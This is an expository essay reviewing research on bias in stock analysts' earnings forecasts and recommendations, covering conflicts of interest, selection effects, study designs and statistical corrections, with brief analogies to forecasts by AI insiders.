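A "buy" recommendation doesn't include a number to compare with the outcome, so Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, used the share price instead. They looked at 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 "buy" recommendations made in the following year, 112 by the lead underwriters' analysts and 102 by others. Over the 12 months after the recommendations, the underwriters' picks returned an average of 5.3 percentage points less than companies of similar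 size, while the other analysts' picks returned 13.1 points more.

Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations for its own clients with its recommendations for other companies. The other companies did better at 12 of 14 banks, so weak analysts at certain banks would not explain this gap. But part of the gap may exist because the two groups of analysts recommended shares that were already moving differently. In the 30 days before a recommendation, shares picked by the underwriters' analysts had fallen by 1.6% compared with similar companies, while those picked by other analysts had risen by 4.1%.

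### Is bias worse where checking is slow?

These results suggest that analysts with a stake shade the forecasts that are slow or hard to check and leave the others alone. Lin and McNichols and Agrawal and Chen both offer this as one possible explanation. The next earnings release exposes an analyst who inflates a quarterly forecast, but by the time a five-year forecast can be checked, few people remember it and the analyst may no longer follow the company. In Agrawal and Chen's data, the median analyst had been forecasting a given company's earnings for only about 13 months. Dechow and colleagues add that an influential annual ranking of analysts considered the accuracy of their earnings forecasts and their stock picks, but not their growth forecasts. If AI insiders behave the same way, their risk estimates are probably biased, because those are also slow or hard to check.

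These findings could have other explanations, though. An extra point of growth for five years changes a company's value far more than a few cents on next quarter's earnings, so an analyst who wanted to prop up the share price would push the growth forecast even if people checked every forecast equally carefully. Analysts may also agree more about next quarter than about the next five years, and companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them. In all these studies, the forecasts that are harder to check also matter more to the share price and leave more room for honest disagreement. A cleaner test would compare forecasts that differ only in how soon anyone can check them.

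Some evidence goes against the rule. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts in Europe were more optimistic about companies their banks had underwritten, in both earnings forecasts and recommendations, and that no single country accounted for the result. However, it compares those companies with others that the same analysts followed, so it has the same weakness as a comparison with a peer group that covers different companies. Lin and McNichols themselves found a small exception. Analysts at the secondary banks in a share sale (the co-underwriters) tended to forecast slightly higher earnings for the next year, and theirs was the higher forecast of the pair in 214 of the 373 cases where the two differed.

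The evidence on recommendations is also more mixed than the ratings alone suggest. Lin and McNichols followed share prices for as long as each recommendation stood, and found that investors who took the underwriters' advice did no worse than those who took the unaffiliated analysts'. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that analysts with larger conflicts gave more favorable recommendations, especially during the late-1990s boom, but that their advice performed no worse over the following year. Underwriters' analysts may know more about the company, which would offset some of their bias. Michaely and Womack's result differs, perhaps because they studied newly listed companies, where outsiders had less information to question an analyst's claims.

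Quarterly forecasts are easy to check, but they can still be distorted. Agrawal and Chen found that analysts at firms that relied on commissions changed their quarterly forecasts more often and by larger amounts, and each change gives clients a reason to trade. Frequent updates could just be good service, so they also looked at bold revisions, which move a forecast far from the average of other analysts' forecasts. Such revisions usually make a forecast more accurate, but at the firms that relied most on commissions the improvement was less than half as large. These analysts served their employers without making their forecasts consistently too high or too low, so a researcher who measured only bias would have missed the distortion.

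On balance, the rule seems to be a reasonable way to guess which analysts are more optimistic, but a poor way to tell whether a forecast is right. It has the most support for growth forecasts, where several studies with different designs agree. Even there, the gap between conflicted analysts and their closest peers is under one percentage point a year, which is small compared with the errors that all analysts share.

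### Forecasts that managers can beat

Boards and investors often judge managers by whether the company beats the analysts' forecasts for the quarter, so a manager who enjoyed high forecasts in spring may want low ones by the time the results come out. An analyst who wants to please the manager can start with a high forecast and lower it as the results approach.

An analyst covering the company with the $50 share price forecasts earnings per share of $2.40 in February, $2.25 in June, $2.15 in October and $2.08 in January, shortly before the company reports $2.10. The first forecast is too high by 0.6% of the share price, and the last is too low by 0.04%. A researcher who averages all four forecasts finds optimism of 0.24%, while one who looks only at the last finds slight pessimism. The company can announce that it beat expectations, although it earned 30 cents per share less than the analyst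 first forecast.

Ke and Yu (2006) note that some studies assume managers like optimistic earnings forecasts, others assume they like pessimistic ones, and a more recent one assumes they like optimistic forecasts at first and pessimistic ones just before the earnings announcement. Someone who made the wrong assumption would mistake an analyst's attempt to please managers for independence.

A falling forecast is not enough to show that an analyst is trying to please anyone. Analysts are also slow to react to bad news, as Francis and colleagues explain, so their forecasts would fall as they caught up. But slowness would leave the final forecast a little too high, so it can't easily explain why so many final forecasts are a little too low.

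Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2007), in *Analysts' Conflict of Interest and Biases in Earnings Forecasts*, argue that this problem got worse in the 1990s, when share prices were rising, investment banking was booming, and banks risked losing a client after a disappointing quarter. They found that the distribution of earnings surprises shifted over time, and that it became easier to predict which companies would meet or beat their forecasts. The shift was stronger for fast-growing companies, where the conflicts were greater, and weaker in other countries and among analysts without ties to investment banking. The comparison between analysts with and without those ties is the most useful, because a general change in the economy or in accounting should have affected both groups.

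An analyst can be too optimistic in recommending a company's shares and too pessimistic in forecasting its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared recommendations and earnings forecasts that an analyst published at the same time. Analysts who were genuinely optimistic showed it in both. Those who distorted their views on purpose recommended the shares too favorably but forecast slightly lower earnings. This combination makes sense because small investors may buy on the recommendation, while managers like a forecast that the company can easily beat. A researcher who looked only at these analysts' earnings forecasts would conclude that they were cautious.

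Analysts can also keep a forecast low by leaving out good news. In research described by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts lowered their forecasts and avoided raising them when the news was good. They passed on some of that news in other parts of their research, which paying clients could read. Anyone who relied on the published forecast would have underestimated how much the analyst knew.

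The signed error should be reported with the date and type of forecast. An analyst's errors could average near zero over a year if the analyst forecast earnings too high for eight months, then low enough in the ninth for the company to beat easily.

### A few very large losses

The average error can also mislead when the forecasts are honest. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $2.10 a share and a 10% chance of losing 90 cents, because it may lose a lawsuit. Averaged over both possibilities, its earnings are $1.80. An analyst who honestly forecasts the most likely result, $2.10, will be exactly right nine times out of ten and $3 too high the tenth time. Over many such companies the average error is 30 cents, or 0.6% of a $50 share, which is as large as the affiliated analyst's error in the first example.

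An analyst who forecast $1.80 would have an average error of zero, but the forecast would be 30 cents too low nine times out of ten and $2.70 too high the tenth time. Its average miss would be 54 cents, compared with 30 cents for a forecast of $2.10. If employers and clients judge analysts by the average size of their misses, the sensible forecast is the median, $2.10.

Zhaoyang Gu and Joanna Shuang Wu argued in 2003 that analysts who aim for the median outcome will look optimistic on average. Companies have more very bad surprises than very good ones, partly because they tend to report large losses all at once, so the median is often higher than the mean.

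In Francis and colleagues' data, about 18% of the forecasts for the current year were for companies that went on to report a loss, but these forecasts accounted for about 69% of the total optimism. Their average error was 9.4% of the share price, compared with 0.9% for profitable companies.

Sorting companies by how the year turned out automatically makes analysts look too optimistic about companies in trouble, so this result doesn't show that analysts are biased mainly about those companies. The analyst who forecast $1.80 has no bias, yet looks $2.70 too optimistic about the companies that lost their lawsuits and 30 cents too pessimistic about those that won. The result for profitable companies is therefore more informative. Analysts should look pessimistic about these companies if they forecast the mean, and about right if they forecast the median, but 64% of their forecasts were too high.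 So the skew in earnings probably explains much of the average optimism, but not all of it.

### Companies that adjust their own results

The company can influence the outcome used to judge the analyst. It calculates its own earnings, and accounting rules let it use judgment about matters such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Suppose an analyst forecasts $2.08 and the company is on course to earn $2.06. The managers decide that slightly more customers will pay, which adds 3 cents, and the company reports $2.09. The forecast goes from 2 cents too high to 1 cent too low, although neither the forecast nor the business has changed.

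Managers sometimes lower reported earnings instead. In a bad year, they may write off every doubtful asset at once, since a loss of $2 may not embarrass them much more than a loss of $1, and next year's profits will look better. An analyst who expected an ordinary bad year then appears far too optimistic. Jeffery Abarbanell and Reuven Lehavy, whose work Francis and colleagues discuss, linked both habits to the errors that other researchers had blamed on analysts. Small adjustments help produce the many cases in which companies just beat forecasts, and large write-offs help produce the few enormous misses that make forecasts look optimistic on average.

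Anyone who is the subject of a forecast and also supplies the outcome it is scored against can affect the score in this way. An AI lab could do so if it decided for itself whether its latest model had reached a milestone that its staff had forecast.

The problem also affects growth forecasts. Dechow and colleagues cite evidence that managers inflate earnings around the time of a share sale. Suppose a company earns $2.00 a share but reports $2.20 in the year of the sale, then earns $3.20 five years later. Its true growth is almost 10% a year, but growth from the reported figure is less than 8%. An analyst who correctly forecast the growth of the business would look about 2 percentage points too optimistic, several times the gap that Lin and McNichols found between affiliated analysts and their peers. Comparing analysts who follow the same company avoids this, since they all share the same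 inflated starting point.

Analysts also have some influence over the outcome. In I/B/E/S, the database that Agrawal and Chen used, the outcome can differ from a company's published earnings. If most of the analysts following a company want to leave out a cost, such as the expense of closing factories, the database leaves it out of the outcome too. A forecast that ignores factory closures should be compared with earnings that ignore them, but this practice also lets analysts decide together which bad news the outcome includes.

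The choice of earnings figure can make a large difference to the measured error. Suppose every analyst forecasts $2.10 a share, and the company earns $2.10 before a charge of 50 cents for closing factories. The I/B/E/S figure leaves out the charge, so the error is zero. The published accounts show earnings of $1.60, which makes the error 1% of a $50 share price. Francis and colleagues took their outcomes from the published accounts, leaving out only a few items such as discontinued businesses, and found that 61% of even the latest forecasts were too high. Agrawal and Chen used the adjusted figures and found that more than half were too low. Part of the difference may come from comparing annual forecasts with quarterly ones, but some of it is probably due to how each study defined earnings.

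## Separate incentives from selection and sincere belief

Underwriters' analysts forecast slightly higher growth for their banks' clients than other analysts do, and they rate the shares more favorably. The fees may not have caused this optimism, because the two groups of analysts may have differed before any bank earned a fee.

Some of the difference between analysts' forecasts can come from the companies they cover. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts forecast average earnings of $1.37 a share and other analysts $1.68. When they looked only at companies that had recently sold shares, the gap shrank from 31 cents to 7. So about three quarters of the gap reflected the kind of company that sells shares, not the analysts' honesty.

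Matching the companies doesn't settle the question either, because analysts choose which companies to follow, and companies choose their banks.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose a company is going to earn $2.00 a share, and five analysts privately estimate $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.20. Their average is correct, so the group has no bias. The two with the lowest estimates decide that the company isn't worth their time and follow other companies instead. The three who remain publish honest forecasts that average $2.10, which is 10 cents too high. The company then decides to sell shares and hires the bank whose analyst forecast $2.20. She is now an affiliated analyst with the highest forecast, although her forecast hasn't changed.

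Selection produced the whole gap in this example. *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) found signs that analysts do behave like this. The study, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms and 3,774 companies. Analysts started covering companies when their information was favorable and dropped them when it wasn't, so the bad news rarely appeared in their last report. The companies' profits fit this account. Return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake, was higher for companies that analysts had just added than for those they already covered. It was lower for companies they dropped, and lowest for companies that none of them covered. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) goes further and treats the attention analysts give a company as a clue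 to how well they expect it to do.

An analyst can also start out neutral and sincerely become too optimistic. She may trust the managers she talks to every month, or assume that her own bank would not have backed a weak company. The remaining explanation is strategic distortion, where the analyst doesn't believe what she publishes.

| Explanation | When the optimism starts | Where it appears | What happens if the incentive disappears |
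|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | before the bank has the company's business | in everything the analyst says about the company | nothing, if she keeps covering the company |
| Sincere misjudgment | as she gets closer to the company or to colleagues who like it | in everything she says about the company | little at first |
| Strategic distortion | when there is something to gain | only where it pays | she soon stops |

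Financial incentives can also operate through selection, by affecting which companies analysts cover. McNichols suggested that analysts prefer companies with good news because good news produces more trades and helps them stay on good terms with managers, who may later need a bank. An analyst who chooses companies for those reasons doesn't have to write anything she doesn't believe.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that the remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Fines, or a strict separation of research from investment banking, may stop analysts who distort on purpose, but an analyst who sincerely overrates a company needs help noticing it.

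Evidence that seems to show a conflict of interest can also be explained by sincere belief. In later work with Hsiou-wei Lin, McNichols and O'Brien found that affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade a company, and took this as a sign of a conflict of interest. Kolasinski and Kothari (2004) disagreed in *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity*, arguing that an analyst who sincerely believes in a company will also be slow to downgrade it, because she gives less weight to bad news about it.

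### One analyst, two audiences

One way round this objection is to compare two things that the same analyst says about the same company to different people. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test depends on who listens to recommendations and who listens to earnings forecasts. The argument goes like this:

1. Small investors take recommendations literally, and large investors don't. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used records of trades from 1993 to 2002, and treated trades under $20,000 as those of individuals and trades over $50,000 as those of institutions. After a "buy", small investors bought and large ones did nothing. After a "hold", small investors did nothing and large ones sold.
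2. Forecasts work the other way round. Large investors bought when an analyst raised a forecast and sold when the analyst cut it. Small investors tended to buy after any new forecast, whether it had gone up or down.
3. An analyst who wants to stimulate trading should therefore exaggerate the recommendation. Small investors will buy, and large investors will allow for the exaggeration. Exaggerating the forecast brings in no extra small investors and annoys the large ones, who vote in the annual rankings of analysts. It also gives the company's managers a target that they may miss.
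4. A sincere optimist has no reason to treat the two differently. If she expects higher earnings than other analysts do, she should also recommend the shares, because prices usually rise when a company beats expectations.

Among sincere analysts, those with the most favorable recommendations should also have the highest forecasts. If the most favorable recommendations come with the lowest forecasts, some analysts are probably distorting their views strategically. But a positive link doesn't show that the analysts are sincere, because an analyst who exaggerates her recommendation may also sincerely like the company, which could raise both her recommendation and her forecast.

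Malmendier and Shanthikumar paired each earnings forecast that an analyst made in the last 80 days before a company announced its annual earnings with the analyst's current recommendation for that company. They measured both against the average of the other analysts. Unaffiliated analysts with more favorable recommendations tended to make slightly higher forecasts, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Affiliated analysts with more favorable recommendations tended to make lower forecasts, and chance would produce a relationship that negative only about 3% of the time.

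The effect was fairly large. On a $50 share, the average forecast in the sample was about 11 cents below the other analysts' average. When an affiliated analyst's recommendation was one standard deviation more favorable, a typical-sized difference, her forecast was about 6 cents lower still. With the same difference in recommendation, an unaffiliated analyst's forecast was less than a cent higher.

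To check whether affiliated analysts are simply a different sort of person, Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked only at analysts who were affiliated with one company and unaffiliated with another at the same time. The negative link for the affiliated companies was almost identical to the one in the full sample, and there was still no link for the unaffiliated companies. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because the same people behaved differently depending on whether their bank had the company's business.

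The design also helps explain slow downgrades. Affiliated analysts waited 68 days longer than others to downgrade a company, but they updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed, with average differences of no more than three days. If they had sincerely discounted the bad news, their forecasts should have lagged as well. Their forecasts also agreed better with their next recommendation than with their current one. They seem to have accepted the bad news and included it in their forecasts months before they changed their recommendations.

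But a gullible analyst could produce the same pattern. Managers like forecasts they can beat, so they have reason to talk down the coming results while praising the company's long-term future. An analyst who believed them on both points would sincerely publish a low forecast and a glowing recommendation. Affiliated analysts may be especially likely to believe them if they are closer to the managers. The test therefore rules out general enthusiasm better than it rules out misplaced trust.

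Recommendations and forecasts are also judgments about different things. A "buy" means the analyst thinks the shares are cheap, and shares can be cheap after a bad year, so an honest analyst might expect poor earnings and still recommend the company. This doesn't explain why only affiliated analysts showed the pattern.

### When a rival analyst disappears

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied whether competition between analysts reduces bias. Simply comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would mislead, because analysts tend to cover companies they like. Hong and Kacperczyk therefore looked for an event that changed the pressure on analysts without changing the companies they covered. When they made the simple comparison among large companies, having one fewer analyst was associated with at most 1 cent of extra optimism on a $50 share,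 and with none in some versions.

So they used mergers between brokerage firms. If two firms each employ an analyst who covers the same oil company, the merged firm usually needs only one of them. For example, Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody in December 1994, after a trading scandal at Kidder. Both firms had covered the same 234 companies, and only nine of Kidder's 51 analysts stayed on. The scandal was in government bonds, so it gave nobody a reason to change their view of those companies' earnings.

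Hong and Kacperczyk found 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 companies. They measured how analysts' average error changed from the year before a merger to the year after, then subtracted the change over the same period for companies similar in size, recent returns, number of analysts and share price relative to assets. If a recession had made every analyst look too optimistic that year, the subtraction would remove its effect.

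The affected companies lost about one analyst each, and the forecasts became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price, which is 6.5 cents on a $50 share. That is about six times the largest estimate from the simple comparison, though still small beside a typical error of $1.35. The effect depended heavily on how many rivals were left:

| Analysts covering the company before the merger | Extra optimism on a $50 share |
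|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 8.5 cents |
| more than 20 | 1.5 cents, which could be chance |

The merged firm might have kept the more optimistic of its two analysts, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind. Hong and Kacperczyk therefore repeated the calculation using only analysts at other firms and still found a rise of 5.5 cents. They also checked that the companies' actual earnings hadn't moved and that the optimism hadn't been growing before the mergers.

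Selection cannot easily explain this, because the analysts at other firms had chosen their companies before the merger and became more optimistic after someone else lost a job. Hong and Kacperczyk think that independent analysts keep the others honest. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer who argued in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. Analysts at other firms then reported the same bad news. But more than 20 analysts covered Citibank, so the example also shows that many competing analysts can stay quiet for a long time.

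However, a sincere analyst might also become more optimistic when a rival disappears. Analysts read each other's reports, and someone who no longer sees a skeptical colleague's arguments may forget them. The mergers are good evidence that competition restrains optimism, but they can't show whether the remaining analysts believed what they wrote.

The result may not extend to recommendations. In an early version of their paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts made more favorable recommendations about companies that more analysts covered. They argued that competition won't remove a distortion that benefits both analysts and large investors. But they had no mergers to study, so their finding may only mean that popular companies attract both more analysts and more favorable recommendations.

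### When a client wants bad news

A company that sells shares always wants its analysts to be optimistic, so an affiliated analyst's optimism could be sincere, the reason the analyst was selected, or an attempt to please the company. In an acquisition, the buyer sometimes wants analysts to be optimistic and sometimes doesn't care, and the company being bought may want them to be pessimistic. Kolasinski and Kothari saw that this variation would help separate the three explanations.

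Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $1 billion for a target company in its own shares. If its shares cost $50, it must hand over 20 million of them, and if they cost $40, 25 million. Until the two sides fix the number of shares, the target's owners gain from negative reports about the buyer. Once the number is fixed, they gain from positive reports, because they will soon own shares in the buyer. If the buyer pays in cash, its share price doesn't affect the deal.

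When one company buys another, both hire banks to advise them, and the banks' analysts keep publishing reports about both companies. If the buyer is paying in shares, it might select a bank whose analyst already admires it, because that opinion would help justify a high share price. In a cash deal, the analyst's opinion of the buyer doesn't help the bank do its job, so the buyer has much less reason to select a bank for its analyst. An analyst who still upgrades the buyer is probably doing a favor for a client that may make more acquisitions.

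In the published version, from 2008, Kolasinski and Kothari report two results that point to conflicts of interest. Analysts at the buyer's bank upgraded the buyer around the time of a deal, even when it paid entirely in cash. Analysts at the target's bank became optimistic about the buyer only after the two sides had fixed the number of shares. Sincere optimism usually wouldn't follow that timing, because the target starts to benefit from a higher price for the buyer's shares once the number is fixed.

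The 2004 draft, however, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For 2,555 deals completed between 1993 and 2001, Kolasinski and Kothari found no significant bias in forecasts and only weak effects in recommendations, and they doubted that companies were buying favorable coverage with fees. The draft classified deals by whether shares made up more than half of the price, while the published results are for deals paid entirely in cash or entirely in shares. This may explain some of the change, since a deal that is 60% cash still gives the buyer some reason to care about its share price. Even so, a result that depends on such choices deserves less confidence than the study's elegant design suggests.

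The cash deals also have an innocent explanation. The analyst may think the buyer has made a good purchase, especially if colleagues she respects worked on it. The evidence from the target's bank is harder to explain this way, because the analyst would have to change her mind about the buyer at just the right moment.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar mention research by Alexander Ljungqvist, Felicia Marston and William Wilhelm, who found that analysts responded to pressure to be positive, but that their positive recommendations didn't win their banks any underwriting business.

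### Whether optimists get better jobs

The studies described so far infer the incentive from what analysts publish. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked whether the incentive exists. They couldn't see analysts' pay, so they tracked job moves among 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Moving from a regional firm to Goldman Sachs or Merrill Lynch usually means more money and prestige, and moving the other way usually means less.

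Accuracy did matter, as extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the average were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. If 10 out of every 100 ordinary analysts moved up, for example, 19 out of every 100 optimists would.

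Two further comparisons suggest that the firms' business interests played a part. Accuracy had less effect on whether analysts moved down, and optimism had more, when they covered companies that their employer had underwritten. Accuracy also mattered less between 1996 and 2000, when share prices were soaring and firms had the most to gain from promoting shares. Hong and Kubik give the example of Merrill Lynch, which replaced Jonathan Cohen, who valued technology companies by traditional methods, with the much more enthusiastic Henry Blodget.

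This is good evidence that firms rewarded optimism, but it doesn't show that any analyst exaggerated in response. Carla, who inflates her forecasts on purpose, and Dev, who sincerely admires the company, would both get the better job. If firms promote people like Dev for long enough, the most prestigious firms will be full of sincere optimists. Outsiders would then see a large gap between those firms' forecasts and everyone else's. A rule against dishonest forecasts would not change that gap, because it would come from whom the firms select.

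The reason for the reward is also uncertain. Ke and Yu found that biased forecasts affected analysts' accuracy and their risk of being fired whether or not their employer did any investment banking. They think analysts bias their forecasts to please managers, who then give them better information. If so, a firm that promotes such analysts may be rewarding their access to managers rather than optimism itself.

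### Following one person for years

A long record of one person's forecasts can separate the explanations without an unusual event. If selection causes an analyst's optimism, the optimism should appear in her first forecast about a company and stay roughly the same. If the managers or her colleagues have sincerely won her over, it should grow with her tenure. If she is being strategic, it should follow what her bank stands to gain and fall when the bank loses the client.

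Averages by length of service can be very misleading. Suppose four analysts overestimate earnings by 0, 2, 4 and 6 cents, and none of them changes. Their average is 3 cents. If the two least optimistic lose their jobs, the average among those left is 5 cents, so optimism seems to grow with experience. Hong and Kubik's results suggest that this is a real danger, because the analysts who moved down were disproportionately those with low forecasts. The average analyst also stayed in their data for only a little over four years. A study of tenure must therefore compare each person's forecasts with their own earlier ones, and even then the veterans in it will be an unusual group.

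Malmendier and Shanthikumar followed individual analysts, but they studied how consistently each one distorted, not length of service. They counted an analyst as distorting whenever her recommendation was more optimistic than her forecast. Analysts who did this for one company also did it in their next forecast for a different company 79% of the time, compared with 67% for analysts who hadn't. On another measure, based on the recommendation that an analyst's own forecasts imply, the figures were 70% and 32%.

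The habit also persisted when the incentive changed. On the simpler measure, affiliated analysts who distorted did so again with the next company 86% of the time if they were affiliated with it too, and 78% if they weren't. So affiliation had some effect, but much of the behavior seems to depend on the individual analyst.

The percentages overstate how common distortion is because they count any gap above zero. If recommendations and forecasts differed only by chance, about half of the gaps would be positive. The simpler measure classified 76% of unaffiliated analysts' forecasts as distorted, and many of those were probably noise or a harmless habit of pairing generous ratings with cautious forecasts. The difference between analysts who had distorted before and those who hadn't is more informative than the percentages themselves.

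### Using the same designs elsewhere

None of these designs requires a stock market, but each requires something that researchers can't always find. For two of them, researchers also need to know the eventual outcome, or at least that the event being studied didn't change it.

| Design | What another field must have | Does it need the outcome? | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two audiences | the same person's statements on one subject to two groups who react differently | no, other forecasters are the benchmark | the two statements answer different questions |
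| Outside shock | an event that removes a critic or a payment for unrelated reasons | no, if the event leaves the outcome unchanged | the event also removes information |
| Reversed incentive | clients who sometimes gain from pessimism, and a known date when their interest changes | no, other forecasters are the benchmark | honest reasons to change one's mind on the same date |
| Job changes | records of who moved where, and a ranking of employers | yes, to compare people of equal accuracy | employers reward something that goes with optimism |
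| Long record | dated forecasts by the same people before and after their circumstances changed | no, if the question stays the same | people with unwelcome views leave |

To see whether opinions change when the incentive reverses, one could study an expert witness who testifies for plaintiffs in some trials and for defendants in others. One could also follow a drug researcher who leaves a company for a university. But researchers who leave may have been unhappy with the company for years, so what they said before leaving matters as much as what they said after.

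The two-audience test takes the least effort, since it needs no merger or resignation and can use statements people have already made. It is also easy to get wrong, because a gap like the one in the survey of graduates could be mistaken for dishonesty unless the person answers the same question in the same format both times.

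## Correct a biased forecast

A reader can correct a forecast without knowing why it is biased. Ben's forecasts were always 5 cents too high, so an investor could subtract 5 cents without finding out whether Ben was dishonest or just fond of the company. Real analysts are harder to correct, because their errors vary and their habits change. Statistical methods have removed nearly all of their average optimism but very little of their total error.

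### Fit a line to past forecasts

The simplest method uses an analyst's past forecasts and the earnings that followed. Plot each pair on a graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and find the straight line that comes closest to the points. Suppose it is:

outcome = 0.10 + 0.85 × forecast

If the analyst now forecasts $2.40 a share, the corrected forecast is 0.10 + 0.85 × 2.40 = $2.14. This formula takes 26 cents off this forecast but only 5 cents off a forecast of $1.00, and it slightly raises a forecast of 50 cents. Subtracting the analyst's average error from every forecast would correct some too much and others too little.

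One analyst rarely provides enough points to fit a reliable line, since many follow a company for little more than a year, so researchers pool forecasts. Eric So (2012), in *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors*, used 51,591 pairs from 1980 to 2009. Each pair was a company's annual earnings and the analysts' average forecast from about seven months before the year ended. The line was:

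earnings = −0.277 + 1.054 × forecast

This lowers $2.40 to $2.25. It takes 22 cents off a forecast of $1 and less than a cent off a forecast of $5, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example. This may be because companies with low forecasts are more likely to report large losses.

Differences between forecasts accounted for 58% of the variation in earnings, and the correction can't raise that share. The correction is a rising straight line, so it keeps the companies in the same order. If analysts expected the wrong company to earn the most, that company will still rank first in the corrected forecasts.

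A more ambitious version predicts each forecast's error from the company's characteristics, such as its size or recent growth. This can mislead, according to So. Suppose analysts inflate forecasts for their banks' clients, and most clients are young companies. A researcher who can't see the client lists will find that forecasts for young companies are too high and will mark all of them down, including the honest forecasts for companies that aren't clients. The correction is right on average as long as the share of clients among young companies stays the same, but it goes wrong when the banks find older clients.

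### Forecast earnings without the analysts

To avoid this problem, Eric So ignored the analysts' errors and predicted earnings from companies' accounts and share prices. His formula uses last year's earnings, dividends, growth in assets and a few similar figures. On average, each extra dollar of last year's earnings added 67 cents to the forecast. He estimated the weights from earlier years' data, so an investor could have made the same forecasts at the time.

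These forecasts were 11 cents a share too low on average, which could be chance. The analysts' forecasts were 22 cents too high, an error chance could not explain. The gap between the two forecasts also helped identify where analysts were going wrong. Earnings fell short of the analysts' forecast 60% of the time in the fifth of companies where analysts were most optimistic compared with the formula, and 50% of the time in the fifth where they were least optimistic. Analysts tended to move towards the formula's forecast as the results approached.

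But the analysts' forecasts correlated more closely with actual earnings than the formula's did (0.78 against 0.73). Analysts know things that don't appear in last year's accounts, such as whether a new product is selling, and that knowledge mattered more than the formula's lack of bias.

Machine learning allows a more flexible formula. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023), which covers 1986 to 2019, used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts companies into groups in steps. It might first split them by whether they earned more than 5 cents a share last time, then split each group by share price, and so on. Its forecast for a company is the average earnings of past companies that ended up in the same group. The random forest had 2,000 trees, each built from a different 1% of the data, and was trained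 only on results that were already public.

In the table, the typical miss is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| How far ahead | Analysts' average error | Random forest's average error | Analysts' typical miss | Random forest's typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.8 cents too high | none | 28 cents | 28 cents |
| Three quarters | 7.2 cents too high | 0.2 cents too high | 36 cents | 35 cents |
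| One year | 15.4 cents too high | 2.7 cents too high | 83 cents | 82 cents |
| Two years | 38.4 cents too high | 0.4 cents too low | $1.42 | $1.38 |

The random forest removed almost all the bias, but its typical miss was only slightly smaller than the analysts'. Even for forecasts two years ahead, where analysts were most optimistic, bias made up only about 7% of their average squared error. The rest came from errors that differed from company to company and year to year. Someone who had known in 1986 that these forecasts would average 38.4 cents too high could have subtracted that amount from each one and had a typical miss of about $1.36, a little smaller than the random forest's.

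The random forest isn't independent of the analysts, because their forecasts were its most important input, ahead of past earnings and the share price. Van Binsbergen and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts add information missing from the accounts and economic statistics. The random forest is unbiased because it was trained on more than a million actual results, which set how much it relies on the analysts' forecasts.

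Share prices offer another test of the benchmark. If it correctly identifies which forecasts are too high, shares in those companies should disappoint investors who believed the analysts. Shares in the fifth of companies whose analysts were most optimistic compared with the random forest lost 0.14% a month on average, while those in the fifth with the least optimistic analysts gained 1.32%. Using the simpler formula, Eric So had found a similar but smaller gap of 5.8 percentage points a year. However, van Binsbergen and colleagues report that most of the gap from such simple formulas vanished after about 2000. They suspect that researchers had chosen the inputs because they were already known to have worked, a mistake that anyone who builds a correction from past data can make.

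### What large investors do about it

The two-audience test relied on large investors discounting recommendations while small ones take them literally. Trading records also show whether either group adjusts for an analyst's affiliation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared trades after recommendations from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts between February 1994 and July 2001. They counted a trade as a purchase if the buyer was the one in a hurry, and as a sale if the seller was. They compared the balance of purchases and sales with its usual level for that company. In the table, 0.10 means the balance was a tenth of a standard deviation further towards buying than usual, and a negative number means it was further towards selling.

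| Recommendation | Large investors, unaffiliated analyst | Large investors, affiliated analyst | Small investors, unaffiliated analyst | Small investors, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 0.112 | −0.017 | 0.243 | 0.220 |
| Buy | 0.011 | −0.057 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| Hold | −0.091 | −0.092 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

When an analyst whose bank had ties to a company rated its stock "strong buy", large investors did almost nothing, while small investors bought nearly as eagerly as they did when the analyst had no such ties. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias turned the large investors' behavior into a half-joking guide for everyone else, who would read each recommendation one step down, so that "buy" means "hold", and two steps down if the analyst's bank has ties to the company.

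Small investors would have lost less by following something like this guide. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated one-year returns for an investor who took recommendations literally, buying on "buy" or "strong buy" and selling on "sell" or "strong sell". The returns were 17.8% worse than the shares' earlier performance would predict when the advice came from affiliated analysts, and 4.5% worse when it came from unaffiliated analysts. For an investor who bought only on "strong buy" and sold on everything else, they were 3.9% and 2.5% worse, respectively.

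The 17.8% is probably exaggerated, because analysts often recommend shares that have just done unusually well, and such a run is hard to repeat. Ordinary returns on companies that had recently sold shares show a smaller gap. Following affiliated analysts' advice literally earned 11.5% in a year, compared with 13.8% for following unaffiliated analysts. Buying shares in every such company when it sold them, without any advice, earned 15.8%.

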